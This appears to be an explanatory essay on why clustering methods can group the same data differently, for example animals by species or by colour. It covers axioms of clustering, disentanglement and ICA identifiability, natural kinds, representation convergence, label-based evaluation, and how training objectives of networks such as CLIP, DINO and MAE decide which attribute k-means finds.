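*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, September 2026) removes the contradiction without fixing the number of groups. Its methods return a hierarchy, a tree of groups within groups. A hierarchy can contain both species and breeds, so a method no longer has to choose between nested partitions. Richness now means that for every partition, some distances make all its groups appear in the tree. Consistency means that if all the groups of a partition appear, they still appear after we sharpen that partition, although new groups may appear inside them. The paper also requires that renaming the items make no difference. Single linkage satisfies all these axioms if it joins all tied groups at once. The corresponding versions of five other standard linkage methods each fail at least one.

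Uncountably many methods again satisfy the axioms, and uncountably many of these conflict pairwise. Two methods conflict if, for some data, they return groups that partly overlap and so cannot belong to one tree. The methods in one such conflicting family differ only in the power to which they raise the distances before forming groups.

The methods do agree on groups that are far enough apart. This separation can be measured by the ratio of the largest distance within a group to the smallest distance between a member and an outsider. Kuroda and colleagues prove that each method returns every group whose ratio is below some cut-off, and that any finite collection of methods has a common cut-off. Because no single cut-off works for all methods, they also consider requiring a method to reproduce exactly any hierarchy that the distances already encode. Every method that meets this requirement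 returns all groups with a ratio below 1.

In the four-animal example, if we stretch the colour axis by 10%, the white cat and the white dog are 2 apart and the nearest black animal is 2.2 away, so the ratio is 0.91 and all these methods return the colour groups. If we shrink the axis by 10% instead, the ratio for the cats is 1.8/2 = 0.90, and all the methods return the species groups. On the original square, they can return neither grouping. A method that ignores names must return both "cats" and "white animals" or neither, and no tree can hold both because they share the white cat but neither contains the other.

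Kleinberg's theorem and all these replies take as given the white cat's distances from the black cat and the white dog.

### Recovering species and colour as separate factors

A learner might avoid choosing a grouping by recovering species and colour as two separate numbers and letting the user group by either. In such a representation, called disentangled, each underlying factor has its own number, and a change in one factor changes only that number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

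The idea is easiest to see with two continuous factors. Let $z_1$ be an animal's size and $z_2$ the brightness of its coat, and suppose that they are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so on a graph the animals form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Now turn the axes by 45°:

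$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes size with brightness. An animal with size 1 and brightness 1 has u-coordinates (1.41, 0). Increasing only its size to 2 changes both coordinates, giving (2.12, −0.71).

Two hypothetical machines produce photographs of animals. The first draws a size and a brightness at random and renders the animal. The second draws two other values, $u_1$ and $u_2$, at random, converts them into a size and a brightness, and renders the animal in the same way. Both machines produce any given photograph with the same probability, so no one could tell which machine made the photographs, even with an infinite supply of them. A learner that recovers size and brightness has disentangled the factors of the first machine but not those of the second.

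The proof extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a joint density, even if their cloud of points isn't round. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentiles to Gaussian values, rotates the resulting round cloud, and then reverses both conversions. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many rival sets of factors.

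The theorem does not cover species and colour as we coded them on the square, because yes-or-no attributes have no density. But species and colour have a similar ambiguity. If they are independent and evenly split, then so are species and "matched", an attribute that is true only of white cats and black dogs.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of success on arbitrary data, but a model can still succeed on particular datasets. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that a model may naturally settle on the true factors instead of a mixture of them. This requires a model with an inductive bias towards certain solutions, and data for which those solutions are correct.

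#### More than 12,000 trained models

To find out whether existing methods had such a bias, Locatello and colleagues tested six variants of the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers (here ten) and reconstructs the image from them. Each variant modifies the training objective to encourage disentanglement. They trained every variant at six strengths of this modification, with 50 random seeds, on seven image collections of simple shapes, cars and other objects. They knew the true factors behind every image, so they could score the results with six measures of disentanglement.

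On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Variant and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

A user without labels would need a way to recognise the runs that happened to disentangle well, and Locatello and colleagues did not find one in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). Figures available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the variant and regularisation strength on a labelled collection and reusing them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials when only the collection changed, and in 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement changed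 too. The measures are themselves uncertain, since they can differ in what they count as disentangled.

Locatello and colleagues tested one network architecture on fairly simple images and fixed the six strengths in advance, so some variants might have done better at other strengths. The experiment is good evidence that these particular objectives did not reliably supply the missing bias, but it does not show whether a different bias would work.

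### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Other researchers have worked out which assumptions would be enough. Much of this work is in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from measurements that mix them, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, ICA can recover them except for their order and scale. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes how extra information about each item, or assumptions about how the sources produce the data, can give a similar result when the mixing is nonlinear.

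#### Extra information

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) traces the first route to Hyvärinen and colleagues (2019) and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020). Both groups assume that each item comes with an additional observed variable, that the factors are independent given its value, and that the factors' distributions change with that value.

The photographs show why this helps. Suppose each one carries the name of the shelter that took it. In shelter A, size and brightness both have variance 1. In shelter B, size has variance 4, because the shelter takes in both toy breeds and very large dogs, and brightness still has variance 1. In shelter A the cloud is round and the rotated axes work as well as the original ones. In shelter B the cloud is elongated, and the covariance between the rotated coordinates is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent. Only the axes for size and brightness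 give independent coordinates in both shelters. (Nonlinear mixing allows more rivals than rotation does, so the general theorems need the extra variable to change the distributions in more varied ways.)

The shelter's name does not give the learner an animal's size or brightness. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses equally indirect information about physical systems. Its learner receives recordings grouped by system but not the properties that distinguish the systems, and this grouping breaks the rotational symmetry.

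*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the 2019 and 2020 results guarantee recovery as the number of examples grows without limit, but do not give the number of examples needed in practice.

#### Assumptions about structure

The second route needs no extra variable and instead assumes that each factor affects only some of the measurements, a property called sparsity. Suppose we measure each animal's body length, which depends only on size, and its average pixel value, which depends only on brightness. Both measurements depend on both coordinates if we use the rotated coordinates instead. A learner that selects the description with the fewest dependencies will therefore choose size and brightness. *DSReg* (2026) notes that sparsity can replace the requirement that the sources be non-Gaussian in the linear Gaussian case, where classical ICA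 fails. Some of the sparsity results don't require the factors to be independent, according to *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*.

The answer therefore depends on the assumption being correct. If each true factor affected every measurement, but some mixture of the factors gave a sparser description, the preference for sparsity would lead the learner to choose the mixture. Nothing in the unlabelled data would reveal the mistake.

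Even when the assumptions hold, both routes typically recover the factors unlabeled and in arbitrary order, and the results that use extra information also do not determine the scale of each factor. For example, a learner might return brightness as its first number and size as its second, each on an arbitrary scale. The user still has to work out which number represents which factor and choose one to group by.

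## Whether grouping by species is better than grouping by colour

So far, each animal has had only one number for species and one for colour, which is why the two groupings tie. One possible objection is that cats and dogs also differ in voice, gait, diet, claws and many other traits, while white animals have little in common apart from being white. If this is right, grouping by species is better, and the two groupings tie only because the description of the animals leaves out most of their traits.

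### Adding voice, gait and diet

To test the objection, we can add m further traits to each animal's description, coding each as −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. Suppose at first that the traits follow species without exception. Within a species group, all members then share the same value of every trait, so the only remaining error comes from colour. Within a colour group, half the animals are cats and half are dogs, so species and each of the m traits contribute an error of 1:

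$$J_{\text{species}} = 1, \qquad J_{\text{colour}} = m+1$$

With nine traits, the values are 1 and 10. The tie is gone, and the colour split falls outside any reasonable solution set.

The traits need not match species perfectly. If a trait matches species in only 80% of animals, its average within each species group is 0.6 or −0.6, which leaves an error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the trait is unrelated to colour, its error in the colour groups is 1. Each such trait therefore favours species by 0.36, so three of them outweigh one trait that matches colour perfectly. Few other traits correlate with colour, though white cats with blue eyes are often deaf and tortoiseshell cats are nearly always female.

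### Kinds with many properties in common

John Stuart Mill drew the same contrast in *A System of Logic* (1843). He argued that white things share nothing except whiteness and whatever depends on it, whereas the members of a real kind share an indefinite number of properties that nobody can derive from one another. He advised scientists to form the groups about which they could make the greatest number of general statements, and the most important ones.

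From the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd offered an explanation for why such properties go together. He called natural kinds homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that some underlying mechanism keeps together. Cats share ancestors, breed with one another and have similar genes guiding their development, so an animal with a cat's claws usually has a cat's voice. A cat that cannot meow is still a cat, because no single property is essential.

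Category utility turns Mill's advice into a score. The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed it in 1985, and in the form that the computer scientist Douglas Fisher used two years later it is

$$CU = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} p(c)\left[\sum_{i,v} p(F_i{=}v \mid c)^2 - \sum_{i,v} p(F_i{=}v)^2\right]$$

Here K is the number of groups, p(c) is the share of animals in group c, and $F_i = v$ means that feature i has the value v. The first sum in the brackets is the expected number of features an observer would guess correctly knowing the animal's group, if they guess each value as often as it occurs in that group. The second is the expected number without knowing the group. Dividing by K helps avoid needless groups.

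With nine extra traits there are eleven features, and an observer who knows nothing about an animal guesses 5.5 of them correctly.

| Grouping | Correct guesses out of 11 | Category utility, nine extra traits | Category utility, original square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals together | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats / dogs | 10.5 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| White / black | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four corners | 11 | 1.38 | 0.25 |

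The score can also help choose the number of groups, which the k-means objective cannot do. Once the extra traits are included, grouping by the two species scores better than grouping by the four corners, because dividing further by colour improves only one guess.

Fisher built this score into a program, COBWEB, which sorts objects into a tree one at a time. At each level it tries putting the new object into each existing group, starting a new group, merging two groups or splitting one, and it keeps the option with the highest category utility. COBWEB is a form of conceptual clustering, which Ryszard Michalski defined in 1980. Conceptual clustering methods return a description of each group along with its members. They can miss even a strong grouping if their description language cannot express it.

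### Counting patches of fur

The case for species depends on who wrote the list of traits. Suppose that the list has p numbers for colour instead of one, perhaps because it records the brightness of p patches of fur. The colour split still leaves m + 1, but the species split now leaves p, so colour wins as soon as p exceeds m + 1. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels might contain 3,000 pixels of fur. In even lighting all of them repeat the coat colour, and the comparison becomes 3,000 against 10 in colour's favour. Repeating a feature p times has the same effect on squared distances as stretching its axis by √p, so the number of traits is another form of the choice of scale. (Trained networks do not compare raw pixels, and they differ in how much weight they give to shape and colour.)

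Grouping by species seems better because the 3,000 pixels are one property measured 3,000 times, while voice and diet are different properties. But this distinction is hard to turn into a rule that a program could apply to the numbers. In our example, the m traits are statistically as repetitive as the pixels, since the species determines them all. Analysts can remove repetition by whitening, which combines correlated features and gives every remaining direction of variation the same spread. Here, whitening merges the ten species-related numbers into one direction and the fur pixels into another, so the two groupings tie again.

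Information theory runs into the same trouble. If we treat an animal's whole description as a single variable, learning its species group provides one bit of information about it. Learning its colour group also provides one bit, as does learning its group in the crossed split that puts white cats with black dogs. A score that discounts all repetition therefore cannot choose, and a score that counts features separately depends on the list. (With no limit on the list, Watanabe's theorem applies and all pairs of animals become equally similar.)

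Anyone who counts voice and diet as two properties, but the colours of two patches of fur as one, has to judge which properties derive from which, as Mill required, or know what causes them. Boyd's mechanisms help only partly, because the pigment genes that keep the patches the same colour are also a mechanism.

Still, the objection to the tie has some merit. Suppose somebody will later ask about one of the eleven properties in the shorter list, with each equally likely to come up. Someone who knows an item's species group can answer ten of the eleven possible questions, while someone who knows its colour group can answer one. A person who does not yet know what the grouping is for would therefore do better to sort by species. But this argument relies on a list of likely questions, which has to come from the people who will ask them.

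### What the grouping is for

For a photographer setting the exposure, grouping animals by coat colour is more useful than grouping them by species, because facts about voice and diet do not improve the exposure. Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009) argue from cases like this in *Clustering: Science or Art?* that nobody can judge a clustering apart from its use. They observe that researchers publish dozens of new algorithms a year with scores to prove their quality, while people with data to sort mostly keep using k-means and do not believe in a single true clustering. For every score that ranks one algorithm above another, somebody can invent a score that reverses the ranking.

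Even biological criteria allow more than one way to group organisms. Guyon and colleagues cite the long dispute between phenetics, which classifies organisms by their observable characteristics, and cladistics, which classifies them by descent. No neutral measure of clustering quality could settle this dispute, because the two camps disagree about which question a classification should answer.

How to evaluate a clustering depends on its use. If it is one step in a larger system, such as a music recommender that groups songs to save computation, the developer can compare recommendations with and without it. It doesn't matter then whether the groups mean anything, or even whether they change from one batch of data to the next. Stability matters much more if an analyst is exploring data for hypotheses, because inspecting groups that reflect noise wastes time. Guyon and colleagues know of no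 attempt to measure whether clustering helps with exploration. The photographer's case is of the first kind, so the test is how many pictures come out well exposed.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes a realist aim, which is to discover a structure that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, from a constructive aim, which is to divide the data for a practical purpose. Users with a realist aim must still choose variables and a method. Sociologists can define social classes by ownership, occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact, and the variables they select determine which classes they can find. Hennig considers k-means unsuitable for delimiting species, because a species may vary greatly in size and geographical range and k-means penalises large distances within a group.

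According to Hennig, most clustering methods implicitly define their own truth. For k-means, the true clustering is the one with the smallest squared error. This definition is appropriate if the user wants a central example to represent each group, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Hennig keeps one part of the idea of natural kinds, the experience that reality makes some distinctions very hard to avoid. Researchers should respond by stating which kind of cluster they want and why, so that others can criticise the choice.

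Even if all this is true, the groups can still be real. The philosopher John Dupré, who has defended a position called promiscuous realism since the early 1980s, points out that organisms resemble one another in many ways, and that different resemblances matter for different purposes. Botanists of the time placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but no cook or gardener would call an onion a lily. For Dupré, the botanist's classes and the cook's are both real because each follows resemblances that exist in the plants, and neither takes priority over the other. On this view, the species split and the colour split of the photographs are both real groupings, although one supports many more inferences. The view also allows for bad groupings, such as a random division of the animals into two halves, which follows no resemblance and serves no purpose.

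### Whether capable learners settle on the same concepts

If every capable learner ended up with the same concepts, users might not need to choose between groupings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The main test used about a thousand Wikipedia images with captions. For each image-caption pair, a vision model found the ten images most similar to the image, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to the caption. The score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of pairs that appear in both lists. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

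One of Huh and colleagues' explanations resembles the argument from many traits. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a model that must perform many tasks. However, a model that must answer all kinds of questions about animals needs to represent their colour as well as their species. Huh and colleagues also mapped colours by how often they occur together in images, and compared the result with maps from language models. The arrangements were roughly the same and resembled human colour perception, so the similarity between models extends to how they represent colour.

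#### Challenges to the evidence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two sources of inflated scores. Wider networks score higher on some measures by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To estimate the chance level, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, recomputed the scores and rescaled the originals accordingly. After rescaling, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in a dataset at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances.

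Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether vision and language models agree even on which items are nearest neighbours. With about a thousand images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer exists. When the researchers enlarged the pool to 15 million, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much higher scores. Agreement held steady only if the neighbourhood grew with the pool, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. For example, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car. Both matches are valid, just as grouping by species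 and grouping by colour are, but at a finer level. They also cite Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment varies with how much information the two kinds of data share.

Neither challenge is settled. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. Correcting for the best match among many layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question. They also attribute at least part of the collapse in the larger pool to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a pool of millions than in a pool of a thousand.

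*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes whether models agree about relations from whether they agree about distances. It finds that they agree on relations, both among near neighbours and in the minimum spanning tree. But according to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the links that the trees share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the second result mostly repeats the first. The evidence that models agree on broad categories is fairly good, but the evidence that they share a single geometry is weak. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even real convergence would not establish that the models had found one underlying reality, because they might only share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations.

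#### Natural latents

Other research studies convergence theoretically. In John Wentworth's version, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same concepts. *Natural Latents*, an introductory post, gives two conditions for such a summary, which need to hold only approximately. We must be able to estimate the summary from any one part of the data (redundancy), and once we know the summary, the parts must carry no further information about each other (mediation). For example, we can learn the general properties of dogs from either of two random sets of a thousand dogs, and once we know those properties, the first set doesn't help us predict the second.

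Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in a paper also titled *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions with different internal variables. They prove that if one agent's variables meet these conditions, they can always be expressed in terms of the other's. This guarantee is useful for communication, but it applies to any variable that meets the conditions, and colour can meet them. Either of two random sets of a thousand white animals would reveal the general properties of white animals. Within a single animal, voice and diet both reveal species, while two patches of fur both reveal colour. Which variable meets the conditions therefore depends on how somebody has divided the data into parts. A reader's comment under the *Natural Latents* post raises a related objection, that an analysis is circular if it starts from the premise that dogs are things.

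#### Two models that agree and still group differently

Even if models converged almost completely, they could still favour different groupings. In the earlier example of a square with 25 animals at each corner, one model might stretch the colour axis by 10% and another might shrink it by 10%. In both models, each animal's 24 nearest neighbours are the other 24 animals at its corner, so neighbour overlap with lists of 24 is a perfect 1. CKA between the two models is 0.98. Yet k-means favours grouping by colour in the first model and by species in the second.

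Convergence could still help the user. If capable models reliably learn the concepts that people use, a user who wants one of those groupings may only have to indicate which one, rather than teach the model the concept from scratch. The photographer and the shelter could use the same model, but each would still have to tell it what to sort by.

### Scoring against one set of labels

Researchers who test clustering methods against a single set of labels in effect treat one grouping as the truth. In *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), Hennig traces this practice to the idea that an unobserved category, such as species, defines the real clusters, and he considers the practice overused. The labelled groups may not form clusters in the data (men and women may answer an attitude survey in much the same way), and other, unrecorded categories may define equally valid clusters. Guyon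 and colleagues call the approach "dangerous" for the same reasons.

*On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, a 2010 workshop paper by Färber, Günnemann and colleagues, lists several ways in which evaluation against class labels penalises a sound method. A method scores lower if it sets aside an outlier that belongs to no group, because the labels assign every object to a class. It also scores lower if it splits a class that contains two clusters, or merges two classes that cannot be separated using the data. Finding a different but valid grouping lowers the score too, even though people use unsupervised methods largely to discover things they did not already know.

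The error can make the worse of two methods score higher. Suppose one method separates the cats from the dogs perfectly, while another sorts by colour but puts 30 of the 100 animals in the wrong group. Against colour labels, the first scores 50% and the second 70%. A researcher with only those labels would choose the second method and might report that it was better at clustering in general. Scores that need no labels, such as the compactness of the groups, don't solve this problem, since they tend to favour algorithms that optimise a similar measure.

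Färber and colleagues recommend giving each object a label for each meaningful grouping, and adding another when someone discovers a new grouping. An evaluator can then score a method against the set of labels it matches best. This score needs a correction for chance, as does the best match among many layers. A random division of the hundred animals scores about 54% on average against the species labels alone, and about 56% against the better match of species and colour. The correction has to grow as researchers add labels.

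## How the representation decides which grouping is found

For the animals on the square, somebody chose two features and gave each a scale. With real photographs, people usually leave both choices to a neural network trained beforehand on other images. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and k-means groups the embeddings. One common version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, produces 768 numbers per image. Usually no single number stands for species or colour, so nobody can tell from the list which attribute has the longer scale, even though the scale still determines the grouping.

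Let V be the mean squared distance from an item to the centre of the whole collection. For any grouping, V splits exactly into the k-means objective J, which measures the spread within groups, and the spread B of the group centres around the overall centre μ:

$$J = V - B, \qquad B = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,\lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of items in group k. V is the same for every grouping, so k-means searches for the grouping with the largest B. If shape accounts for 30% of V and colour for 20%, grouping by shape gives J = 0.70V and grouping by colour gives J = 0.80V. Shape gives the lower J, so k-means favours it, and the output may not reflect colour at all. An attribute that accounts for a large share of the squared distance has high salience, meaning it stands out in the representation and an unsupervised method is likely to find it.

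### Shape, texture, colour and count

Clevr-4, the image collection with four answer keys, lets us see which attribute has the largest share in a given network. Vaze and colleagues rendered scenes of one to ten objects by computer. All the objects in an image have the same shape, texture and colour, and the number of objects is the fourth attribute. Each attribute has ten values, so knowing the number of groups doesn't help identify which attribute is wanted. The shapes include cubes, teapots and monkey heads. Most textures are black-and-white patterns, translucent enough for the colour to show through. The values are drawn independently, so the NMI between any two keys is roughly zero.

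In 2023, Vaze and colleagues ran k-means on the embeddings of 8,400 such images from ten pre-trained networks. Chance is about 10%, or nearer 11% once the scorer has picked the best pairing of groups with categories. These are five of the ten:

| Network | What it learned from | Shape | Colour | Texture | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Altered copies of 142 million images | 98.1% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
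| Vision transformer | Object labels | 96.2% | 11.7% | 11.8% | 13.0% |
| DINO | Altered copies of images | 86.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| CLIP | Captions | 78.7% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | Filling in hidden parts of images | 13.5% | 64.7% | 15.1% | 13.9% |

Nine of the ten networks favoured shape, and the tenth, MAE, favoured colour. A small network trained with the full labels scored between 96.8% and 100% on each of the four attributes, so the other attributes are not hard to learn.

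The preference for shape contradicts the finding by Geirhos and colleagues (2018) that networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture. Their test used images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and recorded which animal the network named. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that this kind of test is unreliable for large models, because it shows no clear shape preference in the OpenCLIP family even though other evidence suggests there is one. The two tests also measure different things, since a classifier can rely on a feature that contributes little to the distance between embeddings.

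In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported new k-means baselines for comparison with CoTeMIC, their method of clustering by a named criterion. With CLIP, k-means scored 78.0% on shape and 12.0% on colour. The pattern was the same with two other networks trained on captioned images, ALIGN (94.2% and 11.6%) and SigLIP (94.0% and 11.4%).

They also measured the distances directly. For each attribute, they divided the mean distance between images that differ only in that attribute by the mean distance between images that match only in that attribute. With CLIP, the ratio was 0.80 for colour and 1.25 for shape. This modest difference accompanied a near-total difference in the clustering, much as a 10% stretch decided the grouping of the animals. For playing cards, CLIP's ratios were almost equal (0.99 for suit and 1.02 for number), and k-means recovered neither attribute well. It scored 44.6%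 on suit, where chance is about 25%, and 18.5% on number, where chance is about 8%.

### Colour is still in the embedding

A network may still encode colour even if k-means on its embeddings scores near chance on colour. Vaze and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, deleted them, and ran k-means again. With MAE, deleting three of these directions raised the accuracy on shape almost sevenfold. The embeddings already contained the information about shape, in directions with less variation.

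CLIP's treatment of colour is similar. In *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings on Clevr-4, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.76 for pairs of images with the same colour and 0.72 for pairs with different colours. K-means on these embeddings scored 89.2% on shape and 13.1% on colour. The researchers then used labelled images to train a system that produces a matrix and a shift for each attribute, to apply to every embedding. After the colour transformation, k-means scored 72.1% on colour. A matrix can only stretch, shrink, rotate and mix existing directions, so the colour information must already have been in CLIP's embeddings.

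### How training sets the scale

Comparing DINO and MAE is useful because the versions in the table differ mainly in their training objective. They have the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

DINO belongs to a family of methods that train a network on altered copies of each image, called views. In the contrastive version, the network has to recognise which views come from the same photograph. For a view with embedding $z_i$ and a partner $z_i'$ from the same photograph, the loss is

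$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\,z_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including the partner, and τ (the temperature) sets how sharply the loss separates close candidates from distant ones. The loss falls when partners move together and other views move away.

Suppose the photograph shows a white cat. One view might be a crop of the head tinted blue, and the other a crop of the body tinted yellow. An embedding that records colour places these two views far apart, which raises the loss. An embedding that records species places them close together and away from the dogs. Over many images, training therefore shrinks the colour directions. Whoever included random tinting among the alterations supplied an inductive bias against colour.

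If the alterations only crop the image, colour has the opposite effect, because two crops of one photograph usually contain similar colours and the network can use these to match them. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, point out that contrastive networks trained without colour changes learn much worse representations of object class.

DINO has no explicit term that pushes different images apart, but the same reasoning applies. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a short proof. DINO's loss is a cross-entropy between the outputs for two views, and for a given target output it is lowest when the two outputs are equal. So at the minimum, changing an image's colours leaves the output unchanged. A network that gave every image the same output would also meet this condition, so DINO needs other mechanisms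 to prevent that. The proof describes an ideal minimum, which real training only approaches.

MAE, by contrast, is trained to fill in the missing pixels of an image with most patches hidden, using squared error as the loss. Predicting blue for a red cube produces an error at every hidden pixel of the cube, whereas slightly misplacing its outline produces errors only in a thin strip of pixels. MAE therefore has to retain colour, which probably explains why colour dominates its embeddings.

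The preference for shape in CLIP and in networks trained on object labels likely comes from the training target, since most object labels, and the nouns in most captions, depend more on what a thing is than on its colour. Tinting does not explain this preference. CLIP sometimes favours colour instead. In a test on fruit and vegetables, *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) found that CLIP tended to mistake a yellow aubergine for other yellow things, such as a lemon, and that unusual colours lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The salience of an attribute therefore depends on the images as well as the network.

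### When one feature crowds out another

A contrastive network can also fail to learn an attribute at all, which is called feature suppression. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with images of two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other's width varied between experiments from 20 to 80 pixels. After contrastive training, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier to identify the digits from its embeddings.

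| Width of the other digit | Small digit, contrastive training | Small digit, training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit, so the contrastive network had learned almost nothing about that digit when the large one was at its largest. Accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99% throughout. With a lower temperature, accuracy on the small digit still fell, but only to 39.9% at the largest size.

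This happens because learning new features no longer lowers the loss once the network can match the views. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a random binary code to each image and kept it the same in both views. Ten bits give 1,024 possible codes. In a batch of 1,024 images, that is about one image per code, so the code nearly always identifies the right partner and the picture adds little. Each further bit doubles the number of codes, so the batch would have to double in size for images to share codes as often. A few bits were enough to stop the network learning to recognise the digits. The codes did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the whole image and so cannot rely on the code alone.

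Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these images are artificial, but theory supports the same conclusion. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that when the embedding has too few dimensions, an irrelevant feature can suppress the class feature if it varies more. Larger embeddings reduced the problem in the paper's experiments. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that lowering the contrastive loss further does not in general prevent suppression, and that the features a network learns depend on which pairs of images it compares.

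Low salience and suppression call for different remedies. A user can stretch a faint colour direction, as Fioresi and colleagues did, but no rescaling will recover a digit that the network never encoded. Poor results from distances alone do not show which problem is present. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, edited small objects into photographs of familiar scenes, such as a fruit bowl into a kitchen, then used each photograph's embedding to search for others with the same scene and object. Chance was 20%. MAE barely exceeded it and DINOv2 reached 44%, because the embeddings mostly recorded the scene. Retrieval rose to 96% when the researchers froze DINOv2's layers and added small ones that take the object's name as input. DINOv2 could therefore detect the fruit bowl, even though its ordinary embedding gave the bowl little weight.

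### Features that are easy to extract

This kind of preference persists when networks are trained with labels. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones that predict equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

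Their basic experiment resembles the stretched square. Each example has two hidden numbers, and the network must predict a label of +1 or −1. The sign of the first number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the second matches it 85%. The input combines both numbers in a list of 100 values, with the second magnified 64 times relative to the first. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the magnified number more than an optimal classifier would, even though a learner could undo the magnification by dividing by 64. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, and a proof for simplified two-layer networks agrees with this.

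The researchers then used the two numbers to set the colours of a circle and a square in an image. When both colours were 90% predictive, a standard image network relied more on the circle as it grew. At a relative circle size of four, the network over-relied on the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

Availability and predictivity may be harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a misleading feature's measured availability rose as its correlation with the correct label rose. These experiments do not involve clustering, but they are relevant because k-means is often run on representations from networks trained with labels. According to Hermann and colleagues, earlier work found that when two image features predict a label equally well, networks mainly represent one of them, typically the one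 that was easier to decode from the untrained network. A clustering can therefore favor one feature for reasons that come from neither the labels nor the user.

### Larger and newer models

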